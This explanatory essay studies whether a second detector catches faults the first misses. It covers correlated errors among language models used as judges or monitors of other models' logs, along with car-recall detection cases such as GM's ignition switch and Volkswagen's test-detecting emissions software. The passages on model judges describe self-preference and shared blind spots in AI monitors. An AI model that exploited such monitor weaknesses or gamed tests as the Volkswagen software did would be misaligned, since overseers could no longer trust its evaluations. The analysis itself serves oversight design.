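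Checkers missed 43% of the faults on average and testers 48%. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two rounds of checking would leave 24.4% of the faults, two rounds of testing 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. If the two methods missed faults independently, the mixed pair would leave 20.6%, so they slightly offset each other's weaknesses. For example, one fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers. Another escaped 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers.

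Adding a tester helped more than adding another checker, even though testers did worse on average. This supports hiring a weaker outsider who uses a different method. The experiment did not test the effect of ownership, and a provider that employed both checkers and testers would get the same benefit. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 16 faults. The covariance was slightly positive in one of the two programs, though the mixed pair still did best.

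Littlewood and colleagues also note that a method can find many faults without making a program much more reliable, if those faults rarely cause failures. The formula still works if each defect is weighted by the failures it causes. For safety, one might weight defects by harm instead. The invented example counts a wrong refund and a dangerous instruction as one defect each, so an outsider that finds few defects could still be worth keeping if those are the dangerous ones.

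### Language models as second detectors

Kim and colleagues provide the broadest test of whether a business that uses one language model to read another's logs can get a checker that makes different mistakes by choosing one from a different company. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, Stanford's public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Looking only at these joint errors matters because any two good models will agree on most right answers. The researchers also compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

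On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, after allowing for accuracy and, where the data permitted, for features such as size and architecture. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company, with an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy adding about 5.5 points.

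The measure shows how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but the formula depends on how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty questions or from one especially tempting wrong answer. Still, later work that measures the correlation between errors directly has found much the same pattern. A correlation of 0 means that two models' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the average correlation among 15 recent models was 0.53 within a provider's family and 0.46 across families. On harder questions the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

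The strongest models may share even more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and a vote of five of them and six leading models did slightly worse than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

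Even a real drop in the correlation between two models' errors may only slightly reduce the share of false claims that both miss. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounts for only about half of the shared misses. The rest is the product of the two models' error rates, which is the overlap expected if their errors were independent. Shared misses ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a customer choosing a model to monitor another should consider its accuracy before who made it.

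The judges that Kim and colleagues tested also overrated weaker and related models, because they marked wrong answers correct when they would have given the same answers. Earlier studies had documented self-preference, in which a model favours text it wrote. Hiding the author's name might reduce that favouritism, but it cannot stop a judge from accepting an error it would have made itself. An integrated provider that grades its agents with its own model may therefore miss defects and overestimate its agents.

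Errors in model-written code are also correlated. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then took majority votes among groups of five programs. Groups from a single model achieved 24% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and groups from more than one model achieved 44%. Failures coincided most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is indirect evidence about code review, since the models wrote code and did not inspect it. A later section covers more direct evidence from a back-test of Anthropic's own code reviewer.

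So changing the provider of the checking model helps, but less than the change of company suggests. Adding more models also soon adds little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With *n* judges and an average correlation *r*, the panel carries as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

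These results are partly about voting, but detecting an error does not require a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right. An investigator can follow up a single dissenting alarm, so a second model can be useful even if it would always be outvoted. The drawback is false alarms, which somebody has to check and which the formula leaves out.

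People seem to share fewer errors than models do. By the same calculation, Kohli found that human annotators were equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the questions. That comparison favors people, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people make did not count as one. Forecasts can be checked against real events instead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

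The shoe shop's best second detector may therefore be its bookkeeper, who counts the shoes rather than relying on the log. Another company's model would read the same log and could make the same mistake about the label.

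## Who starts vehicle recalls

Like the shoe shop's bookkeeper, car owners can see that something is wrong, such as the engine stalling or the brakes failing, but they usually don't know why. In the United States they can report the fault to a regulator as well as the manufacturer, and for decades the regulator has counted how many recalls followed its own intervention. The counts give a rough idea of how often carmakers act on their own and how often an outsider has to prompt them.

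### From complaint to recall

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve cars before they go on sale, so it has to find defects afterwards. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), owners send it more than 6,000 complaints a month, and the division responsible for each manufacturer reads them daily. Investigators also get early warning reports about deaths, injuries and damage claims, and copies of the service bulletins that manufacturers send to dealers.

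According to Damavandi and Astvansh's *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, NHTSA gives each complaint about a possible safety defect a severity score from 1 to 5. The score depends on how badly the fault could hurt someone and whether the driver could detect it. A wheel that comes off without warning would score higher than one that rattles for a month first. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*.

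A formal investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for more information. If doubts remain, NHTSA can move on to an engineering analysis and test the vehicles itself. Among investigations closed between 2009 and 2021, preliminary evaluations averaged 203 days and engineering analyses averaged 539. NHTSA may close the case early if the manufacturer announces a recall.

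NHTSA can also order a recall, but it hardly ever does. GAO's *Auto Safety* (2011), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted seven orders since the agency's founding, all before 2000. NHTSA officials told GAO that they try persuasion because proving a case in court takes a lot of time and staff. Some manufacturers said it was usually in their interest to agree even to a recall they thought unnecessary, because a public argument with the agency could put off customers.

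Manufacturers themselves must notify NHTSA of any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and then offer a free repair. But a manufacturer files its report once it has determined that such a defect exists, so a company whose engineers only suspect one has a reason not to hurry the investigation. Fines discourage such delay. In 2010 NHTSA twice imposed the maximum penalty of $16.375 million on Toyota for reporting accelerator pedal defects too late.

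In official statistics, a recall is "influenced" if the manufacturer made it after NHTSA investigated or pressured the company, and "voluntary" or "uninfluenced" otherwise. The labels are a little misleading, since nobody ordered the influenced recalls either.

### How many recalls NHTSA prompts

Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, studied recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. Recalls started by the government tended to be larger and less hazardous, and to involve older models and financially weak companies. Manufacturers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls.

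Later counts cover the whole industry. The table combines GAO's yearly figures for 2000 to 2009 with those in NHTSA's latest annual report (2026). It leaves out recalls for breaches of specific safety standards, because GAO did not count them.

| Years | Defect recalls of vehicles | Influenced by NHTSA | Share of recalls | Share of recalled vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | 4,404 | 1,006 | 23% | 61% (2005–2009 only) |
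| 2010–2019 | 6,402 | 927 | 14% | 42% |
| 2020–2024 | 3,651 | 129 | 4% | 31% |
| 2025 | 649 | 86 | 13% | 59% |

Including recalls for breaches of standards, NHTSA influenced 2,046 of the 15,859 vehicle recalls from 2005 to 2025. These were 13% of the recalls but covered 40% of the recalled vehicles, averaging about 113,000 vehicles each, compared with about 25,000 for the other recalls. This is consistent with Rupp and Taylor's finding about recall size, but the annual figures cannot confirm their finding about hazard.

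The share of influenced recalls fell sharply before rebounding in 2025. One possible reason for the fall is that NHTSA opened fewer investigations. Damavandi and Astvansh counted 65 in 2015, 28 in 2016 and 12 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. But manufacturers may also have become quicker to act, or NHTSA may have persuaded them to recall vehicles without a formal investigation. NHTSA now opens few investigations. Its *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* report 38 in the four quarters to March 2026, a period in which owners filed 76,304 complaints and manufacturers began 1,008 recalls of vehicles and equipment.

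### Who found the defect

The table shows that carmakers started 96% of the recalls from 2020 to 2024 without NHTSA stepping in, but it doesn't show who discovered the defects. A manufacturer that starts a recall may have learned of the defect from almost anyone. GAO lists complaints, warranty claims, injuries and property damage among the evidence manufacturers use, and much of this evidence comes from owners and the mechanics who repair their cars.

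Even NHTSA's contribution is hard to see in the statistics. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) classifies a recall as voluntary if NHTSA opened no investigation into the vehicles beforehand. This definition includes recalls that manufacturers began after informal discussions with NHTSA. In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but carried out only 88 formal investigations, and it explained the low number partly by saying that such discussions often led to recalls without an investigation.

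Singh (2021) estimates in *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect* that 66% of recalls between 2003 and 2016 concerned parts that carmakers had bought from other companies. The same part can go into many makes. Takata's airbags, for example, led to recalls by 19 carmakers. When carmakers share a supplier, any of them can find a defect that also affects the others, even if the others then report their own recalls as voluntary.

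The manufacturer usually has more evidence than the regulator, NHTSA. When NHTSA opened an investigation, it had received 44 complaints on average, while the manufacturer had received 222. Damavandi and Astvansh conclude that NHTSA's counts systematically understate the harm and that the agency needs to rely more on manufacturers' data. This supports the argument for a single, well-informed detector. A carmaker can see a pattern in reports that NHTSA would need years to collect, although those reports still come from people outside the company.

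### Acting before the regulator does

In the supplement to their paper, Rupp and Taylor use a small mathematical model to explain why the government might end up with the less hazardous recalls. After some cars have failed, the regulator chooses which models to study, and it can afford only a few studies. Each manufacturer then decides whether to study any of its remaining models. Once it has studied a model, it recalls the cars if

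*r* × *G* ≤ *q* × *p* × *k*

Here *r* is the cost of repairing one car, *G* is the share of owners who bring their cars in, *p* is the chance a car will fail dangerously, *k* is the compensation for a failure, and *q* is the chance the company will still be solvent when it has to pay. Suppose one car in 10,000 will fail and each failure costs $1 million in compensation. A company certain to survive can expect to pay $100 per car if it does nothing. Repairs cost $120, but only 70% of owners bring their cars in, so a recall costs $84 per car and the company recalls the cars. If the company has a one-in-five chance of going bankrupt before it has to pay, the expected compensation falls to $80, which is less than the cost of a recall, so the company doesn't start one.

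Manufacturers study the models with the worst safety records because they are most likely to want to recall those. The regulator would waste money by studying them too. It does better to study moderately dangerous models, expensive repairs and shaky companies. In terms of the formula for two detectors, the regulator aims for a negative covariance by looking where the manufacturer is likely to miss or ignore a problem.

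The model assumes that every injured owner gets compensation. In practice the owner may have to show that the car was at fault, which is difficult if only the manufacturer can trace the failure. So the financial pressure on a manufacturer to look for defects partly depends on outsiders being able to find them.

In Rupp and Taylor's model, the regulator moves first. Singh instead models the manufacturer and regulator as deciding at the same time, each guessing what the other will do. Singh's data cover 23 makes from 2003 to 2016 and seven kinds of component that carmakers mostly produce themselves, such as engines and suspensions. For each make and component, the two sides decide every quarter whether to start a recall. Singh first uses the complaints, crashes and other facts in the data to estimate how likely each side is to act, then tests whether each side's decision depends on the estimated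 probability that the other will act.

Manufacturers were more likely to start a recall when NHTSA was more likely to seek one. NHTSA's decisions did not detectably depend on what the manufacturer was likely to do. More crashes also made manufacturers more likely to act but had no clear effect on NHTSA. This is consistent with Rupp and Taylor's idea that NHTSA leaves the worst cases to the manufacturers.

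The main difficulty is that strong evidence of a defect should prompt both the regulator and the manufacturer to act, even if neither is thinking about the other. Singh allows for the evidence in the public data, but not for what both sides know privately, such as test results they have exchanged. An extension to deal with this is planned but not yet included in the estimates. To separate the effect of the regulator from that of the evidence, Singh relies partly on changes in NHTSA's administrative expenses, which can't explain why one manufacturer faces more pressure than another in the same quarter. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. It is easier to believe that the effect exists, because manufacturers told GAO much the same thing and NHTSA describes it happening in 2019.

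If manufacturers do act early to avoid being caught, an outside detector can be valuable even when it finds nothing. Suppose a manufacturer suspects 100 defects. It would issue recalls for 40 of them anyway, and for another 30 only because it expects the regulator to find them. The regulator finds 5 of the remaining 30. The statistics would show 70 voluntary recalls and 5 influenced ones, but without the regulator there would be 35 fewer recalls. The calculation in the previous section would count only the 5, because it treats the manufacturer's behaviour as unchanged when the regulator is removed.

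An outside firm that can read an AI system's logs might have a similar effect on the provider. The provider has more reason to fix a fault this week if the shoe shop's integrator is likely to find it next week and tell ten customers. Replacing the integrator with the provider's own engineers would remove that pressure, and a count of the faults the integrator had found would not show the loss.

The threat works only if the manufacturer takes it seriously. Singh cites a 2015 government audit that found NHTSA set aside 90% of complaints to concentrate on certain kinds of incident. Singh also cites an interview in which the agency's head said that seven to nine people had to look through 77,000 complaints. In another essay, Singh finds that about $417,000 of extra lobbying by a carmaker in a quarter was associated with one fewer voluntary recall, and that recalls started by the regulator also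 fell. The effect is surprisingly large, since the companies averaged only 1.1 voluntary recalls a quarter. The estimate also assumes that political donations by people living near a carmaker's headquarters and factories affect its recalls only through its lobbying. Still, it is a reminder that a public regulator's incentives can be less than fully independent of companies, even when they don't own it.

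### Three defects that outsiders found

In some General Motors cars from the early 2000s, a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the ignition out of the "run" position. The engine then cut out, the power steering failed and the airbags did not inflate in a crash. GM engineers knew by 2004 that the switch could slip, but the company treated this as an inconvenience. In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number. When other staff later investigated why airbags failed in the older cars but not the newer ones, they found the same switch listed for both.

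Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in Georgia in March 2010, and her parents sued. Their lawyer hired an engineer, Mark Hood, who bought a replacement ignition switch and compared it with the one from her car. The part numbers matched, but a plunger inside the new switch was longer and held the key more firmly. In April 2013, the lawyer questioned a GM engineer about the difference under oath. GM reported the defect to NHTSA in February 2014, and by the end of March its recall covered 2.6 million cars. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

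GM issued the recall about ten months after the engineer's testimony and about ten years after it first knew of the problem. NHTSA had considered a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but saw no clear trend. It also had a 2007 report by a Wisconsin state trooper, who had concluded from a single fatal crash that the ignition had probably slipped and disabled the airbags. Under Astvansh and colleagues' definition, the recall was voluntary because NHTSA had not opened an investigation before it.

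Hood could work without GM's permission or data because he needed only an old part and a new one, and any dealer would sell him the new one.

The warning about Firestone tyres came from claims data. Sam Boyden, an analyst at the insurer State Farm, noticed that the tread kept peeling off one type of tyre, often on Ford Explorers, which could then roll over. In July 1998 he emailed NHTSA about 21 such failures. An insurer is well placed to connect cases like these because it handles claims from many drivers. NHTSA did not open an investigation then or when he sent more cases in 1999.

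In February 2000 a Houston television station broadcast a report on the crashes, and many complaints followed. NHTSA opened an investigation in May. On 9 August, just over two years after Boyden's first email, Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, of which about 6.5 million were probably still in use. NHTSA later linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the United States. Boyden had carried out the first four steps of the detection chain, from noticing the symptom to reporting it, but nobody at NHTSA acted on his report. Later that year Congress passed the TREAD Act, which, according to GAO, strengthened NHTSA's power to make manufacturers warn it early about possible defects.

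Volkswagen's case involved pollution, so it came under the Environmental Protection Agency and California's air regulator instead of NHTSA. The company's diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. A nonprofit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, hired West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on the road. The group hoped to show that American diesels were clean and was not looking for fraud.

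In 2013 the university's engineers tested three cars on the road with portable equipment. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and carried out a recall that did not fix the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, and the Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation on 18 September, 16 months after the results were published and about seven years after the first of the cars went on sale.

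The regulators were independent of Volkswagen in ownership, but they tested cars on the same laboratory cycle that the software was written to recognise. Repeating that test in more laboratories would not have exposed the problem. The university found it because it used a different method.

In all three cases the manufacturer already had evidence. GM's engineers had complaints about the switch, Firestone had injury claims about its tyres, and Volkswagen employees had written the software. At Volkswagen, more information inside the company would probably not have been enough, because the company was hiding the defect on purpose. GM might have solved the puzzle years earlier with better records, and a manufacturer with complete data on every part and repair would have had a good chance of doing so.

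But people remember these cases because outsiders succeeded where the manufacturer had failed, so the cases don't show how often that happens. When a carmaker spots a pattern in its warranty claims and recalls the cars before anyone gets hurt, owners get a letter and the recall gets little press coverage, if any. Some of the 13,813 uninfluenced recalls since 2005 must be of this kind, though nobody has counted them. The famous cases also leave out the outsiders who raised false alarms. Of the 577 investigations that NHTSA closed between 2009 and 2021, 309 led to at least one recall and 268 to none. Some of the 268 were presumably false alarms, which took up engineers' time at both the agency and the company. Others may have been like the ignition switch in 2007, a real defect that did not yet look like a trend.

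## What repairers and inspectors see, and what the carmaker keeps

A mechanic who replaces the same part on five cars in one month may know about a defect before anyone at the factory does. Whether others find out depends largely on who employs the mechanic, because the American warning system gets most of its repair data from manufacturers, who hear mainly from their own dealers.

### Early warning reports

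After the Firestone crashes, the TREAD Act made carmakers regularly send NHTSA data that might point to a defect. Every quarter a large carmaker lists the claims and notices that blame its vehicles for deaths or injuries. It also counts property damage claims, complaints, warranty claims and field reports, sorted by model, year and part of the car.

A field report is a written account of a failure sent to the manufacturer by its own staff, a dealer, an authorised workshop or a fleet operator. The definition leaves out independent garages, which also rarely generate warranty claims because carmakers pay their own dealers for warranty work. An independent garage can still write to the manufacturer or fill in NHTSA's public complaint form, but it has no duty to do so and nobody pays for its time.

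The data therefore become sparser as cars age. Most American warranties cover the whole car for only about three years, and after that many owners go elsewhere for repairs. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), about 90% of vehicles regularly visit independent shops, though that figure counts visits, not repairs. Trade groups for independent garages say their members do about 70% of repairs after the warranty ends, but they cite this number when lobbying for access to carmakers' data.

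NHTSA discusses these garages mainly as a way to tell owners about recalls. In a survey of 715 of them, many did not check for open recalls because they lacked the time or staff. When manufacturers and dealers paid garages to refer recalled cars, the share that got repaired almost doubled. Paying garages to report suspected defects might work too, although some would probably send many worthless reports.

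The Department of Transportation's inspector general examined the warning system in the 2015 audit that found NHTSA was setting aside 90% of complaints. Manufacturers sorted their reports into 24 broad categories, but a car can have more than 15,000 parts, so a cluster of failures in one small switch could easily go unnoticed among other electrical faults. NHTSA did little to check that the data were complete, and it departed from standard statistical practice when it searched them for unusual patterns.

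In 2014 Honda admitted that it had not reported 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years, and blamed mistakes in data entry and programming. NHTSA fined it $70 million for this and other reporting failures. Outsiders would struggle to find such gaps in most of the data, because NHTSA keeps the counts of warranty claims, complaints and field reports confidential.

### Evidence the carmaker does not control

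Germany's mandatory safety inspections are a second source. Every car must pass one when it is three years old and every two years after that. Private organisations, the best known of which use the name TÜV, carry out the inspections, and carmakers do not choose the inspector. *TÜV-Report 2027* (Kunde, 2026), the TÜV association's latest, covers about 9.7 million inspections between July 2025 and June 2026. According to the report, one car in five failed with major or dangerous defects.

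With numbers like these, inspectors can compare models, and they can also find faults that the driver has not noticed. But they work through a fixed list, and they record that a joint is worn without establishing whether the design, the roads or the owner caused the wear. They also never see a car that crashes or is scrapped in its second year.

They also see very little of a modern car's electronics. In its *TÜV-Report 2026* (2025), TÜV-Verband complains that inspectors check the high-voltage battery only by looking at it. At present, a carmaker can also change how a car brakes, and the inspector may have no way to tell. The association wants access to the vehicle's original data, the power to verify that a car is running the right version of approved software, and an official register of every change that affects safety, including software updates.

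Germany's largest motoring club, ADAC, wants inspectors to check driver-assistance systems through the car's own self-diagnosis, because test-bench measurements would be laborious and expensive. This would save drivers money, but inspectors would rely on the carmaker's software to find faults in that same software, so they would tend to miss the faults it missed. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official tests because their software detected when they were being tested.

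British cars undergo a similar inspection, the MOT, every year from the age of three. The government publishes anonymised results going back to 2005, and anyone with a car's registration number can look up its record. A researcher can therefore search the results for parts that fail unusually often, without asking the manufacturer. The garages that carry out MOTs can also sell the repairs, which gives them a reason to report too many faults. That bias would distort comparisons between garages more than comparisons between models.

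Insurers see crashes, fires and thefts across every make, and in the United States the Highway Loss Data Institute pools their claims. The pooled claims can show that one model catches fire more often than its rivals. But a claim rarely establishes the cause, and a defect that has not yet cost anyone money does not appear in the claims.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has ranked Tesla's Model Y as the most reliable new electric car based on its survey of owners, who report what bothers them, but German inspectors ranked the same model last.

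### Tesla at the inspection

Tesla resembles an integrated AI provider more closely than most carmakers do. It sells cars directly instead of through franchised dealers, runs its own service centres, collects data from cars on the road and changes their software remotely. Independent garages also repair Teslas, but the company controls much more of the car's working life than a traditional carmaker does.

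The latest TÜV ranking covers 109 models at their first inspection. Nedelea, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Tesla Model Ys Failed Their First German Inspection*, gives these figures:

| Model | Share with major defects | Average distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model Y | 18.5% | 58,000 km |
| MG4 | 16.0% | 37,000 km |
| Tesla Model 3 | 12.5% | 55,000 km |
| Average for the age group | 6.4% | 47,000 km |
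| Mazda MX-30 | 3.0% | 26,000 km |

The Model Y came last for the second year running, with the worst result for a car of that age since the 2015 report. Inspectors flagged worn suspension joints 24 times as often as on comparable cars. Among cars six to seven years old, 27.9% of Tesla Model 3s had major defects, against an average of 13.2%.

Distance explains a little of this. If defects rose in proportion to the kilometres driven, an average car with 58,000 km on it would fail about 7.9% of the time. In the previous year's report, four- and five-year-old cars had driven 62,300 km on average, and only 10.0% of them had major defects. The MG4 did almost as badly as the Model Y on far fewer kilometres (Schmidt, 2026, *Tesla Model Y fällt beim TÜV viermal so oft durch wie*).

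The TÜV association also blames weight, because a heavy battery strains the suspension. But Kunde points out that the Audi Q8 e-tron weighs more than 2.5 tonnes and had major defects in only 3.2% of cases. In the previous year's ranking, the tiny Dacia Spring had major defects in 13.0% of cases after an average of 26,000 km.

Little-used brakes are a better explanation for the MG4's results than for the Tesla Model Y's. An electric car slows down mostly by running its motor as a generator, so its brake discs can rust. Inspectors found bad discs on 10.3% of MG4s and 3.4% of Model Ys, compared with 1.0% of cars in the age group. Even if all the extra Model Ys with bad discs failed for that reason alone, they would account for only 2.4 points of the 12-point gap.

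That leaves maintenance. *德国TV年度车辆检测报告出炉 特斯拉Model Y连续两年可靠性垫底* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Tesla sets no fixed service intervals and cites ADAC as saying that many defects are therefore found only at the inspection. Hyundai, by contrast, makes regular checks a condition of its warranty. Schmidt, who drives a Hyundai Ioniq 5, thinks this partly explains why only 4.2% of Ioniq 5s fail. In an article on an earlier ranking, in which the Model 3 finished last with 14.7%, the trade magazine Auto Service Praxis (2024) had already described the belief that electric cars need almost no maintenance as widespread but false.

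If ADAC is right, the TÜV figures measure the defects that remain after earlier checks. By the time a Hyundai has its first inspection, a mechanic has already checked it and replaced worn parts, while many Teslas arrive without that check. The rankings would then give a rough idea of how much a routine check helps, whoever employs the mechanic.

Cars built on the same platform can get very different results. The Audi Q4 e-tron, the Volkswagen ID.4 and the Škoda Enyaq are mechanically similar, but in the previous year's report 4.0% of the Audis had major defects, compared with 6.1% of the Volkswagens (counted together with the ID.5) and 9.1% of the Škodas. The Škodas had been driven the furthest. Use and upkeep probably account for much of the difference, although the three cars do not share every part.

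However, neglect alone does not explain the Model Y well. Missed services should produce more faults of many kinds, so a 24-fold excess in one type of joint suggests that the joint wears too fast. A mechanic would have found the wear earlier but could not have prevented it. To separate the two explanations, the TÜV association would have to compare Teslas that visited a workshop shortly before the inspection with those that did not, but its ranking lists only models.

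Carmakers without this integration can also do badly. Dacia, Chevrolet and Kia sold through ordinary dealers, and in earlier years their models came last, with major defects in about 11% to 15% of cars. The German figures therefore don't show that integration makes cars worse, but they do show that cars from a company with excellent telemetry can still arrive at inspection with a common mechanical fault. Cars don't normally have a sensor for a loose suspension joint, so somebody has to get underneath and pull at the wheel.

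### What was in Tesla's own records

Tesla may have known about weak suspension parts anyway, from its service centres. In December 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla's engineers had tracked frequent failures of suspension and steering parts for years while the company told some customers that they had damaged the cars themselves. The report drew on interviews and thousands of internal documents from 2016 to 2022. One British owner's new Model Y lost its front suspension the day after delivery. Tesla blamed earlier damage, and the repair cost about $14,000. Tesla called the article misleading.

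An independent dealer might have argued for this customer, since the manufacturer would have paid for a warranty repair. Tesla's service centre belongs to the same company as the department that bears the warranty cost. But the records also support part of the case for integration, because they show that Tesla had noticed the failures, traced them to particular parts and connected cases from several countries. If Reuters is right, Tesla then failed to disclose what it had found.

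Chinese and American regulators got different results from Tesla. In 2020 the company recalled about 30,000 Model S and Model X cars in China because suspension links could break. It did not carry out a matching recall in the United States, where it told NHTSA that it did not believe the parts were defective and blamed "driver abuse".

*Benavides v. Tesla* depended on data that only the company was supposed to have. In April 2019 a Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the Model S sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The victims' lawyers asked for the record, but Tesla said for years that it could not find it.

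The lawyers still had access to the car's Autopilot computer. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that an outside hacker working with the lawyers' experts recovered the deleted data from the computer's memory, including evidence that the upload had succeeded. Tesla then found the file on its servers, and its lawyers said the company had made an honest mistake. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury placed most of the blame on the driver because he had dropped his phone and was pressing the accelerator.

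The experts succeeded because a chip from the wrecked car had survived outside Tesla's control, just as Mark Hood had an old ignition switch to compare with a new one. If the shoe shop's provider runs the agent and loses the log, the shop has no comparable object from which to recover it.

### Repairs sent over the air

The same control over the car lets the carmaker fix some faults within days. On 23 October 2021, Tesla released a new test version of its driver-assistance software to owners who had volunteered to try it. By the next day, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla traced the fault to a breakdown in communication between two chips, switched off the affected features in some cars within hours, and sent out a corrected version on 25 October. According to its recall report, 99.8% of the 11,704 cars had an update by 29 October.

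Ordinary recalls do far worse than that. NHTSA puts the average completion rate at 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, measured after at least five quarters of reporting. For cars up to three years old, the rate is about 87%. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) gives the example of Toyota Camrys recalled in 2013, when 88% of new Camrys were repaired but only 37% of those from 2003 were. Manufacturers often have trouble just finding the owner. One discovered that around 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its notices.

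Remote updates can't be credited with the whole difference. Tesla's best annual rate for recalls from 2014 to 2018 was 91%, but NHTSA did not separate remote repairs from workshop visits, and Tesla's cars were nearly all young. Volvo reached 95%, and at least 94% in every year it had a recall. NHTSA also could not verify the numbers of repaired cars that manufacturers reported. Updates can't fix mechanical faults such as a worn suspension joint. For software defects, though, remote repair has a major advantage because it doesn't depend on an owner who has moved house, thrown away the letter or can't spare a morning for the dealer.

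It also makes it easy to fix a defect without telling anyone that it existed. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had crashed into parked emergency vehicles while using driver assistance. The following month Tesla sent its cars an update that helped them recognise flashing emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall. In October NHTSA wrote to ask why, and reminded the company that it must report safety defects even when it fixes them with an update.

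The rule matters even to owners whose cars have already received the repair. A recall report describes the defect, the cars affected and how the manufacturer says it learned of the problem. Other carmakers can read it, as can people hurt before the update. On the same day, NHTSA asked about agreements that discouraged Tesla's volunteer testers from sharing unfavourable experiences, because the agency relied on reports from drivers.

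An outside check on the repair can be useful too, because a completion rate close to 100% shows only that the cars installed the update, not whether it worked. In December 2023, after a two-year investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them software meant to keep drivers more attentive. Cars with the new software kept crashing, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was good enough.

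### The fight over repair data

Independent garages want some of the data that cars now send directly to carmakers. A mechanic could diagnose an older car by plugging a cheap reader into a socket under the dashboard and reading the fault codes. Newer cars send diagnostic data to the manufacturer over a mobile network, so the manufacturer can tell the driver about a problem and recommend one of its own dealers.

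In 2020 three-quarters of voters in Massachusetts approved a law to change this. It requires cars that transmit such data, from the 2022 model year on, to have a standardised, open platform that lets owners and the garages they authorise read it. Carmakers sued. Subaru and Kia switched off connected services in new cars sold in the state instead of building the platform, so some buyers lost remote features and the companies lost telemetry.

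The carmakers argue mainly that open remote access is a security risk. Diagnosis often requires sending commands to a car as well as reading data from it, and someone who stole the credentials might send commands to many cars at once. NHTSA agreed in June 2023, telling manufacturers that the federal safety law overrode the state's because open remote access could let an attacker operate the steering or brakes. Two months later it accepted a compromise in which garages would connect by short-range wireless, so an attacker would have to be near the car. A federal judge dismissed the carmakers' suit in February 2025, and they appealed.

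The compromise answers much of the security argument, because the serious danger comes from remote access to a whole fleet, while a garage needs access only to the car in its workshop. Restricting outside access has not made carmakers' own systems safe. In 2024 independent researchers showed that they could unlock and start many Kias using only the licence plate number, through weaknesses in Kia's dealer website. The US Federal Trade Commission, in its 2021 report to Congress *Nixing the Fix*, found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications of repair restrictions across several industries. Still, each additional party with access is another that attackers can steal it from, and any scheme needs rules for who checks the garages and who can revoke a garage's access.

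The federal REPAIR Act, reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would extend access nationally by requiring carmakers to share repair data and tools with owners and the repairers they choose. European law goes further. Carmakers already had to give independent repairers diagnostic information. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they could not add their own conditions, such as making a garage register and connect through the manufacturer's server. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has also allowed owners of connected products to obtain the data generated by using them and share it with others.

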